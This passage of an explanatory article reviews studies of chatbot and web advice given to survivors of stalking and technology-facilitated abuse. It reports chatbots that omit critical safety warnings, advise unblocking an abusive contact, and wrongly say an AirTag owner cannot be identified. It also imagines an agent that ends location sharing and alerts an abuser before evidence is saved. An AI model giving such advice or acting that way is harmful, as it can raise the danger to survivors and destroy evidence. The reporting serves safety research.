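Few people can get this help in person. Prakash and colleagues knew of only three such clinics in the United States, in New York, Seattle and Madison. Websites don't make up for this shortage. For *A Taxonomy-Driven Case Study of Australian Web Resources Against Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Srirag, Masood and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify 52,605 pages from Australian government, charity and support sites. Less than 1 per cent of the pages that dealt with abuse were about covert surveillance.

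### What chatbots leave out

Expert reviewers in the study by Prakash and colleagues judged 86 per cent of chatbot answers imperfect, and missing warnings were among the most common faults. The four chatbots gave ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete advice in 81 per cent of cases and left out critical safety warnings in 60 per cent. They failed 88 times to warn against alerting the abuser while collecting evidence, and 80 times to mention that a change could make the abuse worse.

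The experts rated more than half of each chatbot's answers unsafe, from 54 per cent for GPT-4o to 74 per cent for Aimee. Yet the survivors surveyed were most confident about following Aimee's advice. They were no more confident in the answers the experts considered perfect, though there were only 22 of these. A clear, friendly answer may seem safe to someone who can't tell what it leaves out.

In *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) tested newer chatbots and compared them with other sources of help. They gave 50 questions from a decade of posts to a Reddit forum on stalking to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two chatbots for survivors, Ruth and HopeChat. They collected the answers in September 2025, so these models are no longer the latest either.

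The researchers looked for "damaging guidance", meaning advice that could increase the danger or destroy evidence. The percentages for webpages and Reddit cover only content relevant to the question.

| Source of advice | Number assessed | Contained damaging guidance | Fully supported by the experts' reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 250 answers | 19.6% | 16.8% |
| Webpages found through Google | 236 pages | 17.3% | 7.8% |
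| Reddit | 30 threads | 13.3% | 0% |

A survivor who searches the web instead of asking a chatbot is therefore not much safer. One webpage recommended deleting a harasser's voicemails, which might have been evidence. GPT-5, Claude and Ruth suggested unblocking an abusive Facebook contact to recover old messages, without addressing the risk of renewed contact. GPT-5 and Claude also said it was impossible to identify an AirTag's owner, although Apple provides the partial phone number described above.

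Asked about hidden cameras or trackers, Claude suggested that feeling watched might reflect a mental health condition before it addressed the person's safety.

Tabassum and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk steps that the user can reverse, and explaining the possible consequences of the others. This matters even more when a chatbot can act on its own advice. If a survivor tells an assistant to stop a former partner from seeing their location, the assistant might end the sharing within seconds and alert him before the survivor has saved any evidence or found somewhere safe to go. The assistant should first offer to save a record and ask whether he would notice the change.
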